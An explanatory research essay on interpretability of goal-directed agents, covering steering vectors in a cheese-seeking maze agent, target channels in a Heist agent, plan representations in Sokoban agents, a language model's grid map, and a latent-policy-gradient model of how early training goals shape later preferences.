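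The second reply is reasonable as a definition, but it gives up a useful distinction. The reader pointed out that editing beliefs won't give lasting control over a more capable agent. To make such an agent put red balls in a blue basket, you would have to work out which false beliefs would lead it to do so and keep them consistent, while editing a value would be simpler. The team agreed, but said this kind of control wasn't their main interest.

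Most of the evidence suggests that the vectors act on the agent's beliefs rather than its motivations. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the vector stops working when the cheese is somewhere else. The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motivation, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But it may also carry a location, because when Turner took the vector from a very small maze and added it in a large one, the agent went to the middle. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture with thick walls around them, so the top-right corner of a small maze is near the middle of a large one.

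To separate belief from motivation, we need an agent that uses the cheese's location for more than one purpose. Suppose researchers trained an agent to reach the cheese when the maze has a white border and avoid it when the border is black. They could then edit the activation that corresponds to an empty spot.

| What the edit changes | White border | Black border |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's belief about where the cheese is | goes to the spot | avoids the spot |
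| The place the agent is trying to reach | goes to the spot | goes to the spot |

Mini and colleagues did not run such a test, and they couldn't have with this agent, because cheese was always something to approach in training. The devaluation test is difficult with this agent for the same reason.

Another reader suggested testing the subtraction at different layers, which needs no new training. If the cheese were removed from the input picture, the agent would behave as if there were none. The reader expected subtraction to keep working in later layers while the network was still interpreting the picture, and to stop working where it began to plan. Turner tried the cheese vector at every available layer, but only to choose an interesting one, and doesn't compare the results.

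*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) tested the same network in a maze without walls, using every possible combination of positions for the agent and the cheese, and trained probes to detect whether there was any cheese. The probes were almost perfectly accurate at nearly every layer and still about 90% accurate at the final output. Yet the cheese changed the agent's moves only when it was nearby. In the later layers, the cheese's effect on the activations largely faded once the agent was about four squares away diagonally.

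This contradicted the author's expectation that later layers would lose track of distant cheese. It also suggests that the network can detect cheese without the cheese influencing the agent's behavior, as we would expect if a shard activates only in the right context. But the study involved no interventions, and mazes without walls are very unlike the training mazes. The author proposes finding the feature that represents the distance between agent and cheese and then editing it. If setting that feature to "near" made distant cheese attract the agent, we would know that something other than the cheese's location controls how strongly it attracts the agent. Distance is still a fact about the maze, though, so even this edit would not clearly change a motivation.

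### From the cheese's location to a move

Channel 55 is only halfway through the network. A participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers later looked for the source of the misgeneralised goal in the last convolutional layer, just before the network calculates its action. The participant compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, placed so that the way to the cheese is up in one and to the right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't distinguish the two directions.

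Channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 when the agent had to go up to reach the cheese, and to much less when the cheese lay in most other directions. In mazes like those in training, when the total was above 30, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up, and the agent went up. With the cheese outside the training corner, the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the total was above 30, but the cheese was usually in another direction. The later layers seem to have responded to the channel as before, while the channel now indicated the way to the corner instead of the cheese.

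The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes that had cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards. The way to the cheese rarely leads up in these mazes, so weakening any upward push would probably help, and the result isn't strong evidence that the channel holds a goal.

The finding narrows down where things go wrong. The network tracks the cheese correctly halfway through its layers, but near the end its signals for "go up" and "go right" no longer depend reliably on the cheese. Somewhere in between, the cheese and the corner both influence these signals, and nobody has yet worked out what determines which has more influence. If the network has a motivation, it would most likely be found there.

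### What people predicted beforehand

Before publishing any results, Turner posted a questionnaire about the network under the name TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Members of the team had written down their own predictions during the project, and Turner promised to publish them later. The forum post reveals a few of them:

- Using shard theory, the team correctly predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the number of steps. Testing this was the one behavioural experiment that Turner had proposed before the project began.
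- The team expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. For a while they dismissed the mazes in which the agent stopped somewhere else as exceptions, and later called this a mistake.
- They expected the agent to be more likely to choose cheese when the decision square was near the corner. The first regression pointed the other way, but later analysis suggested that this result was a statistical artefact.
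- Turner didn't write down any prediction before moving the positive value in channel 55, which produced the study's best-known result.

Turner gave a 30% chance that the first attempt at the top-right vector would work, and it did. Turner also gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work on at least seven of the other 14 networks, an estimate that turned out to be too cautious.

Readers' answers to the questionnaire varied widely. Of the five who estimated the probability that the network plans towards a single objective, four put it at 10% or less and one at 80%. Several readers thought the network most likely contained something stranger than a single objective or a set of context-dependent goals. One reader was 75% confident that nobody would easily find an edit that sent the agent to the top-left or bottom-right corner of very large mazes at least a third of the time. By the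 team's rough estimates, this prediction held for the bottom-right corner but not the top-left.

The central question is harder to score because it asked what the team would conclude. One reader declined to give a probability that the team would find separate influences for cheese and corner, and wrote "conclude what you want". The complaint is fair because "shard" had no precise definition, so the people looking for shards also had to decide whether they had found any. Turner concluded that they probably had.

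The prediction about straight-line distance is shard theory's best candidate for a success, because a simple account of reward maximisation would not have produced it. But shard theory wasn't the only way to reach it. One reader, who had heard a little about the results, predicted that straight-line distance would matter and the number of steps would not, and expected that approaching nearby cheese would be easiest for a convolutional network to learn. This is plausible because each convolutional layer passes information only a short way across the picture, and walls don't block it. Cheese just behind a wall can therefore affect the calculation at the agent's position in an earlier layer than cheese at the end of a long open corridor.

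According to shard theory, the effect comes from the agent's reward history, since during training the agent was usually close to the cheese when it made the moves that earned reward. An experiment could test this explanation against the one based on architecture by training an agent with the same rewards but a network that can compare distant parts of the picture directly. If straight-line distance still affected the agent's choices, the architecture would be a much less likely explanation.

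## Agents that hold targets and plans in shared features

The cheese-seeking agent had only one kind of object to find, so a channel that tracked cheese could also track its target. An agent with several targets must track which one comes next. It could do this with a separate group of channels for each target and some way of switching between the groups. In a 2026 paper, researchers looked for such groups in an agent that plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection as the cheese mazes.

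In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens the lock of its own colour, and the last lock gives access to a gem. The network is smaller than the cheese-seeking one, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, but it masters the game. The researchers found that the agent doesn't pick the most efficient target, although they had planned to study how it did so. In mazes without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still collected the blue key first about 93% of the time.

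### One set of channels for four targets

The researchers moved the agent along a single path in a T-shaped maze. At every step they recorded its activations four times, once each with the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem at the end of the path. They found that the same channels responded to all four objects, and that a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way along the path whatever the object was. The correlations averaged 0.956 in a layer called conv3a and 0.931 in a later one, conv4a. However, the level of activation was consistently higher for some objects than for others.

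If the level determines which target comes next, shifting it should change the agent's choice. To test this, the researchers put one object in each arm of a cross-shaped maze and added the same constant to every activation in conv4a.

| Constant added to conv4a | Most common first choice | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| −5.8 | red key | 52% |
| 0 | blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | green key | 94% |

The agent could still find its way around after these edits. Steering vectors for particular objects, like those used on the cheese-seeking agent, gave the researchers much less control.

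This seems to happen because activations start a level strongly negative and rise whenever the agent collects something. In one channel of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a level. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the level, when the agent has collected the blue key and the green key is next. If so, the edit changes the agent's record of its progress, which is closer to a belief than to a motivation. The keys always came in the same order, so nothing in training distinguished "the target is the green key" from "one key has been collected".

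This account doesn't explain the red key, which should also become the target when activations rise. In conv4a, however, it takes a negative constant to send the agent to the red key. In the earlier layer conv2a, adding 0.30 sends it there 75% of the time. The researchers suggest there might be some kind of wraparound effect, and say it is hard to predict which constant will produce which target. They also note that the added constants push the network into states it doesn't reach in normal play. The constants clearly affect the agent's actions, but possibly through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

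### Places still to visit

A gentler edit gives better evidence. In normal play, the strongly negative activations lie along the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and those around an object jump to nearly zero once the agent collects it. The researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero. The walls were unchanged, so the agent could still have gone anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm every time.

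Zero is within the network's normal range and is roughly the value the network produces for places where nothing is left to collect, so we can be fairly confident that the agent uses these activations to decide where to go. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the edited arms whatever was in them, so the activations responsible seem to represent where to go and not what is there. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to get this effect reliably.

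The researchers also describe the negative activations as suppressing later targets until their turn, which is hard to reconcile with their result. If negative values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should attract the agent to that target's arm, but doing so keeps the agent away.

### What a probe can read

For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples without changing the network, then test the probe on examples it hasn't seen. High accuracy on those examples means that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

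The researchers trained probes on several layers of the key-collecting network to identify the agent's current target and the direction it should move. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Layer, from input to output | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
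| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

Target identity peaks in the convolutional layers, while direction peaks later and at a much lower score. The researchers conclude that the network first determines its target and then how to reach it, which fits the middle rows well. The first and last rows are less believable, because a low score can mean that the probe failed to learn rather than that the information is missing. Several single channels in conv1a identify a particular key more than 90% of the time, so a probe on the whole layer had useful information available. The network produces its action in fc3, so it would be odd if the direction had vanished there.

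High probe accuracy also doesn't prove that an agent represents its goals internally. *Searching for Goals*, a research write-up, describes an agent trained on Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals from its activations, but equally simple probes did just as well from the raw description of the game state. If you can see that the agent has wood and is standing by a table, you can guess what it will do next without examining its activations. Using the probe directions as steering vectors also failed to change what the agent pursued.

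The write-up concludes from this that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals. I think that goes too far, because when the raw description already contains the answer, the comparison can't show whether the network also represents it. The failed steering is better evidence, although the probe may have found only a correlate of the feature that affects the agent's behavior.

Changing the agent's weights worked much better. The experimenter retrained copies of the agent with new rewards, for example only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. This shows that the transferred weights affect behaviour, but different tasks depended on different sets of weights, and the experimenter found no sign of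 a general slot for the current goal. The experimenter suggests that the agent instead has goal-specific reflexes, and compares them to shards.

### Why the autoencoders found no separate targets

A sparse autoencoder can be used to look for features without labels, whereas a probe can only find what the researcher thinks to look for. The autoencoder is a second network that converts one layer's activations into a larger set of units and is trained to reconstruct the activations from those units. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises active units, so most units should be close to zero for any one input. This can separate features that share channels.

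Suppose a layer has two channels. If the blue key produces activations of (3, 1) and the gem produces (1, 3), an autoencoder can describe them most simply with one unit for each object. But if the blue key produces (2, 2) and the gem produces (4, 4), both lie in the same direction, so the autoencoder needs only one unit, which is twice as active for the gem.

The key-collecting agent seems closer to the second case. The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, each with four times as many units as the layer has channels. The agent played about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the original ones. If the layers had a separate feature for each target that wasn't visible in individual channels, the autoencoders had a good chance of finding it. Instead, individual units behaved much like the channels, and setting a unit to different values at one spot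 could attract the agent as if different objects were there.

An autoencoder with too weak a penalty can reconstruct a layer by more or less copying it, so good reconstruction doesn't rule out finer structure. Most of the successful edits to individual units and channels needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These edits show what the network can respond to, but they are weak evidence about how it chooses targets in normal play.

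Autoencoders can find more specific features in other agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to a small agent that must work out from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets. Some units matched concepts from the task, and others matched particular actions under particular rules. These matches are correlations, so they don't show whether the agent uses the units.

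The key-collecting network has more targets than the cheese-seeking one, but it also has fewer layers and plays a different game, and most of the results come from one point in its training. It is therefore unclear whether networks generally use separate channels for one target and shared channels for several. An experiment would have to vary only the number of targets to show that this number causes the difference.

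### Plans in a box-pushing agent

A map of places still to visit leaves out the moves in between, so it isn't a plan. Sokoban is a better game for studying plans. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull the boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent with no built-in planner or model of the game. Its network has a memory and runs through its three layers three times before each move. Agents of this design solve more levels if they have to wait before moving, which suggests they use the time to plan. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly.

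The researchers guessed that the agent would represent its plan square by square. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. These answers depended on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished the level.

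The simplest probes used only the 32 activations at a given square and had 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban puzzle. A probe on the second layer detected 92% of the upward pushes that took place, and 91% of the upward pushes it predicted were correct. When the same kind of probe received the raw contents of the square instead, it never predicted an upward push. Even with the contents of the eight surrounding squares added, it detected only 31% of upward pushes. The network must therefore have computed much of the answer itself.

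Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes that used a whole layer, with 10,240 weights each, predicted these actions only slightly better than probes that used the raw board, so the agent seems to store its plan as a map of moves rather than a list.

The decoded plans also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have cut the agent off from another box, and the plan switched to a longer route within a few rounds of computation. In levels with a trap at the entrance to a corridor, the agent needed more waiting time for longer corridors. It solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps of waiting to solve at least half at length 14. A search that works back from the far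 end of the corridor would produce this pattern.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added its direction for the appropriate move to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

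| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often had success rates of about 30%, so disturbing the short route accounts for part of the effect, especially for boxes in the first layer. The rest of the effect is good evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes decode. In other levels, which the agent couldn't solve without waiting, some edits let it succeed straight away.

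It is less certain that these edits kept the network's activations within their normal range. Making the edits too strong reduced the success rate, which Bush and colleagues attribute to abnormal activations. The success of weaker edits suggests they did less damage, but a success rate doesn't measure how normal the activations were.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban agent of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Certain channels are active wherever the agent will later push a box in a particular direction. The same channels serve every box and every target. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later move in separate long-term channels until the first box has passed.

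The researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute their activations from the current picture. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero throughout. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

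Editing the path channels directly also changed the agent's next action more reliably than using probe directions. For the channels that track the agent's own path, direct edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe directions 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes gave some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. A probe direction that predicts behaviour very well can therefore still be a poor way to change it.

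They also traced how the network builds a plan. Its filters extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. The filters contain part of a world model, since they encode where each move leads, although the network was never trained to predict this.

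Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They consider the path activations a rough estimate of how good each move is. The training reward included a small penalty for every step, but the activations don't record path length, so the estimate differs from the reward. The agent usually chooses shorter paths only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

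This agent comes closer than the maze agents to Ngo and colleagues' definition of planning towards an internally represented goal. The evidence that it searches is strong, but it is less clear that it has a goal that could be edited separately. Some channels track the targets' locations, and the filters start paths there. But the edits described here changed how the agent moved boxes without giving it a different outcome to pursue.

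### A language model's map of a grid

The maze and Sokoban agents learned their features during reward training, but a network can also learn to represent targets by being trained to predict. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that learned from recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, with no labels for the subgoals. Linear probes could identify the current subgoal about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network. These scores show that the network contains information about the subgoal, but not that this information affects its output.

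Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids written as text, with the goal given in the prompt. They took activations from the last few tokens (pieces of text) before the model began to reason. Each probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square contained the model's position, the goal, a wall or nothing.

On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got 39.1% of squares right, while a probe with an additional layer got 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the linear probe could hardly have done well however the model encodes the goal. It adds a contribution from the activations, which is the same for every square in a grid, to a contribution from the square's coordinates, which is the same in every grid. It therefore can't represent the goal being at one square in one grid and at a different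 square in another. Linear and non-linear probes did about equally well at predicting the distance to the goal, which doesn't involve coordinates, with average errors of about three steps.

In the decoded map, the better probe usually labels several neighbouring squares as the goal, and it often misses walls. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal are still less than two steps off on average, even on 15-by-15 grids.

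If the model acts on this map, its moves should make sense on it. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87% were optimal on the true grid, so the decoded map predicts the model's moves less well than the true grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to treating a blurry location as a single square. They also found that, averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been correct on the decoded map, which suggests that some of its failures come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. But there are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes would be correct on a wrong map by chance.

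Probes decode the map with 75% accuracy before the model reasons and 60% afterwards, while their accuracy for its next move rises from 41.5% to 66.5%. They decode longer plans slightly better before reasoning, but even then they get the first five moves exactly right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing its surroundings towards representing its next action. The model can still consult the map after reasoning, because the grid remains in its prompt.

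To test whether the model uses this information, they copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. These values came from real runs, so each was normal on its own, unlike the constants added to the key-collecting agent. Copying them into one layer at a time never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying them into every layer at once changed it only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing all the activations at those positions is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer, respectively, so neither result shows that the model acts on the map that the probes decoded.

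The probes also had no category for the key that distracted the model when there was no door to unlock. In grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. They did not test this explanation, which would require changing the model's training.

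## How goals learned early shape goals learned later

Researchers have to control what an agent learns first and second to find out whether an older goal, such as one involving keys, can compete with a newer one. Brown and Young did this with small maze agents. They trained each agent to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, then offered it pairs of objects and recorded its choices. The agents started from random weights, so the researchers knew every reward each one had received.

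### Training on one object, then another

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees it as a colour image. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible objects. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of -0.1. The agent trains on each goal for 3 million steps, using PPO and a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters.

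The first analysis covers 108 agents. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each red or black object, which gave 96 more. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy a single colour channel, so they expected the results for the two colours to mirror each other. The second analysis adds agents trained with a distractor, an extra object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

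After training, the researchers tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The objects included a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond). The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. During training, the agents in the first analysis had seen only one object at a time, so they had never been rewarded for choosing one over another.

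### Do the agents have consistent preferences?

To check whether the agents behaved erratically, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one object over the other. This assumption is demanding because an agent that prefers rings to plus signs by 2 to 1, and plus signs to diamonds by 3 to 1, has to prefer rings to diamonds by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

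Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The agents therefore rank objects fairly consistently, even in situations unlike their training. But an agent could rank objects consistently without a concept of any of them, by heading for whatever most strongly activated a single filter.

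### Shape usually outweighs colour

Brown and Young measured how much an agent values a feature, such as redness, by averaging its scores for all the objects that have it. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross was the most salient feature, meaning it most influenced what else an agent would pursue. Black was the least salient, and the walls are also black, so blackness is a poor guide to the goal.

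Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to a known bias in convolutional networks, but other evidence suggests that the bias depends on the network and the task:

- Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs rely mainly on local shape, whereas networks for medical images rely more on colour.
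- Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report the colour, shape and texture of objects. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape most strongly. Brown and Young's network is a plain one.
- Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that colour mattered more than shape to most of their maze agents.

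The ranking may therefore be specific to these objects, each of which is only 16 pixels wide.

### Early values persist and block new ones

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds to other objects. The two-goal agents showed the same pattern on average. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher in these agents than in similar agents that had never trained on those features. Agents trained on more features also pursued a wider range of objects.

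However, the second stage never penalised the agents for these values. An agent learning to reach red crosses never came across a blue diamond. The result shows that early values survive when later training neither rewards nor penalises them, but they might not survive training that penalises them.

The third finding concerns goals that share a feature. When Brown and Young trained the red-diamond agent on a red cross, its preference for red became stronger, but it learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. In some such cases, performance didn't drop when the goal changed, because the agent was already attracted to a feature of the new object.

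Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, which they call blocking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Leon Kamin's 1969 experiment, in which rats first learned that a noise predicted an electric shock. Kamin then presented the noise and a light together before each shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light because the noise already predicted the shock.

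The Rescorla–Wagner model, published in 1972, explains this with a simple rule, which Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, implement in software for simulating such experiments:

change in a cue's strength = cue's salience × learning rate × (maximum strength − total strength of all cues present)

If the noise is already at maximum strength, the bracketed term is zero and the light gains no strength. When Fixman and colleagues made the blocked cue more salient in a simulation, it gained more strength. But an equally salient cue that wasn't paired with a trained cue also gained more, so the gap between them remained.

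Networks often become worse at learning as reward training goes on, and this plasticity loss could also explain weak later values. Its cause is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). Brown and Young consider their results consistent with plasticity loss, but blocking fits them better. A general loss of plasticity should weaken everything an agent learns second, but they found that the new feature was weakened much more when the two goals shared a feature, and that reversing the order of the goals made little difference when they shared none.

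It also supports Turner's expectation that learning to value diamonds early would hinder the robot from developing competing values later, although the effect would protect an unwanted early value equally well.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training on ten numbers instead of millions of weights. These numbers are called latent variables, and there is one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

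v = φ · Sw

Here w is the list of latent variables, φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the object has, and S is a table of saliencies. In the simplest version, each feature has a single saliency, and an object's value is the sum of its features' latent variables, each multiplied by that feature's saliency.

The probability that the agent reaches the object, when the only alternative is to reach nothing, is

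P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Simulated training then adjusts the latent variables to increase

J = P + τ × h(P)

The function h is the entropy, which is highest when P is 50% and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The number τ determines how much the entropy counts, and including it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Each step of training changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) × P × (1 − P) × Sᵀφ

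In the simplest version, Sᵀφ is a list of the saliencies of the goal's features, with zeros for all other features. Training therefore changes only the latent variables for features that the goal has, and it changes the more salient ones faster. It stops when v reaches 1/τ, which we can call the target value. If training runs until then, the result is

new w = old w + ((1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) × Sᵀφ

Here, v is the goal's value before training on it begins, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ.

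The combinations of latent variables that give the goal its target value form a plane (strictly a hyperplane, since there are ten variables). Under the formula, training projects w onto this plane, which means moving it to the nearest point on the plane. Training on a second goal then projects the result onto a second plane.

### A red cross and then a red ring

Suppose every shape has a saliency of 1 and every colour a saliency of 0.5. All latent variables start at 0, and the target value is 4. At that value, the agent reaches its goal 98% of the time.

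The agent first trains on a red cross, which has a value of 0, so training has to add 4. Saliency determines both how fast a latent variable changes and how much that change adds to the object's value, so each feature's share of the increase is proportional to its saliency squared. The cross shape has a saliency of 1 and the colour red has a saliency of 0.5, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1. The cross shape therefore contributes 3.2 of the increase and red contributes 0.8.

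The agent then trains on a red ring. The ring shape is worth nothing yet, but red is already worth 0.8, so training only has to add 3.2. Splitting this in the same ratio adds 2.56 to the ring and 0.64 to red, which brings red to 1.44. The value of the cross stays at 3.2 because a red ring contains no cross.

| Training history | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
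| Red ring only | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3.2 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 2.56 | 3.2 | 1.44 |

The table shows all three findings: shapes gain more than colours, the cross keeps its value, and the ring reaches only 2.56 instead of 3.2 because red already supplies part of the target value. Training order also matters. After training on the cross and then the ring, a red cross is worth 4.64 and a red ring 4. Given both, the agent would choose the red cross about 65% of the time, although it was trained most recently on the red ring.

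If the second goal were a black ring, the two goals would have nothing in common, so the ring would gain its full 3.2 and the order wouldn't matter. If the second goal were a black cross, the shared feature would be the more salient one, and blocking would be much stronger. Black would gain only 0.16, compared with 0.8 for an agent trained on the black cross alone.

### How much the projection explains

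The projection follows from the model's assumptions, so it doesn't by itself show how networks behave. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) shows that simple linear models also project their old solution onto the set of solutions to each new task. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) connects these projections to the Kaczmarz method, a procedure for solving systems of linear equations.

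Something similar seems to happen in large networks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting policy. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

They also trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, whereas training it to imitate supplied answers improved the new skill but weakened old ones. They argue that reinforcement learning preserves old skills because it trains a model on its own outputs, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Both studies measured skills rather than goals, but the same tendency could help an early goal survive.

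### How well the model predicts preferences

Brown and Young fitted the full model by estimating 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents: τ, the entries of S, and a common starting value for the latent variables. The fitted target value is about 1.43, and at that value the agent reaches a lone goal 81% of the time. To compare this model with simpler versions, Brown and Young used a loss that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed choices, where 0 is perfect. In one test, they fitted each version only to agents trained on a single goal, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained on two.

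| Version of the model | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-goal agents predicted from one-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| One saliency per feature | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Earlier goals matter, since the version that uses only the last goal does much worse than the full model. The order of the goals matters far less. No model that adds up feature values could achieve a loss below 0.125 on the full data. The full model closes 89% of the gap between the loss from random guessing and that limit, and the version that ignores order closes 88%.

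That comparison probably understates the effect of order. Brown and Young found strong order effects when an agent's two goals shared exactly one feature, but this was true of only 40 of the 96 two-goal agents in the first analysis, and some agents had only one goal. The last column is a better test, because the two versions are identical for agents with one goal and differ only in how they combine two. The full model's loss there is only about 8% lower. Brown and Young accept that their model may not fully capture how order works.

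The fitted saliencies also show that shape does not always outweigh colour. On the squared scale that determines each feature's share, blue (4.8) and red (4.5) score higher than the diamond (3.5), though lower than the cross (8.9), the ring (6.1) and the plus sign (6.1). Black scores 1.6.

The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. In the fitted model, training on a diamond makes filled circles more attractive but has almost no effect on hollow diamonds, while training on a ring makes hollow diamonds more attractive. The agents seem to have learned to distinguish solid patches from outlines at least as much as they learned shapes, so "values diamonds" may be the wrong description of an agent trained on them.

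### One network design and one seed per agent

Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Their results could depend heavily on the choice of seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and found exactly one competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Individual results in Brown and Young's study, such as the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds, might also be due to the seed.

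Brown and Young argue that the large number of training histories makes up for this, since many of them mirror one another. This helps with the averages, but the 96 two-goal agents are copies of only 12 first-stage agents. If one of those 12 happened to have an unusual preference for crosses, all eight of its copies would start with that preference.

Brown and Young suggest that early values and salient features could matter less if training lasted much longer.

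### Testing the account inside the network

The latent variables summarise behaviour. Brown and Young fitted them to the agents' choices without examining any activations, so a value of 3.2 for crosses doesn't mean that the network stores that number. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) call a pattern of activity a representation only if it can be reliably decoded and has a causal effect on behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that the values in the model meet that standard.

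An internal test could compare agents trained only on a red ring with agents trained on a red cross and then a red ring, using several seeds for each stage:

1. Train probes to report whether a maze contains a ring, and where.
2. Copy the activations that a ring produces into a maze that has no ring, and measure how often the agent goes to that spot.
3. Remove the activity associated with red while the agent is looking at a red ring, and measure how much less attractive the ring becomes. In the worked example, this should cost the agent with two goals 1.44 and the other agent 0.8.

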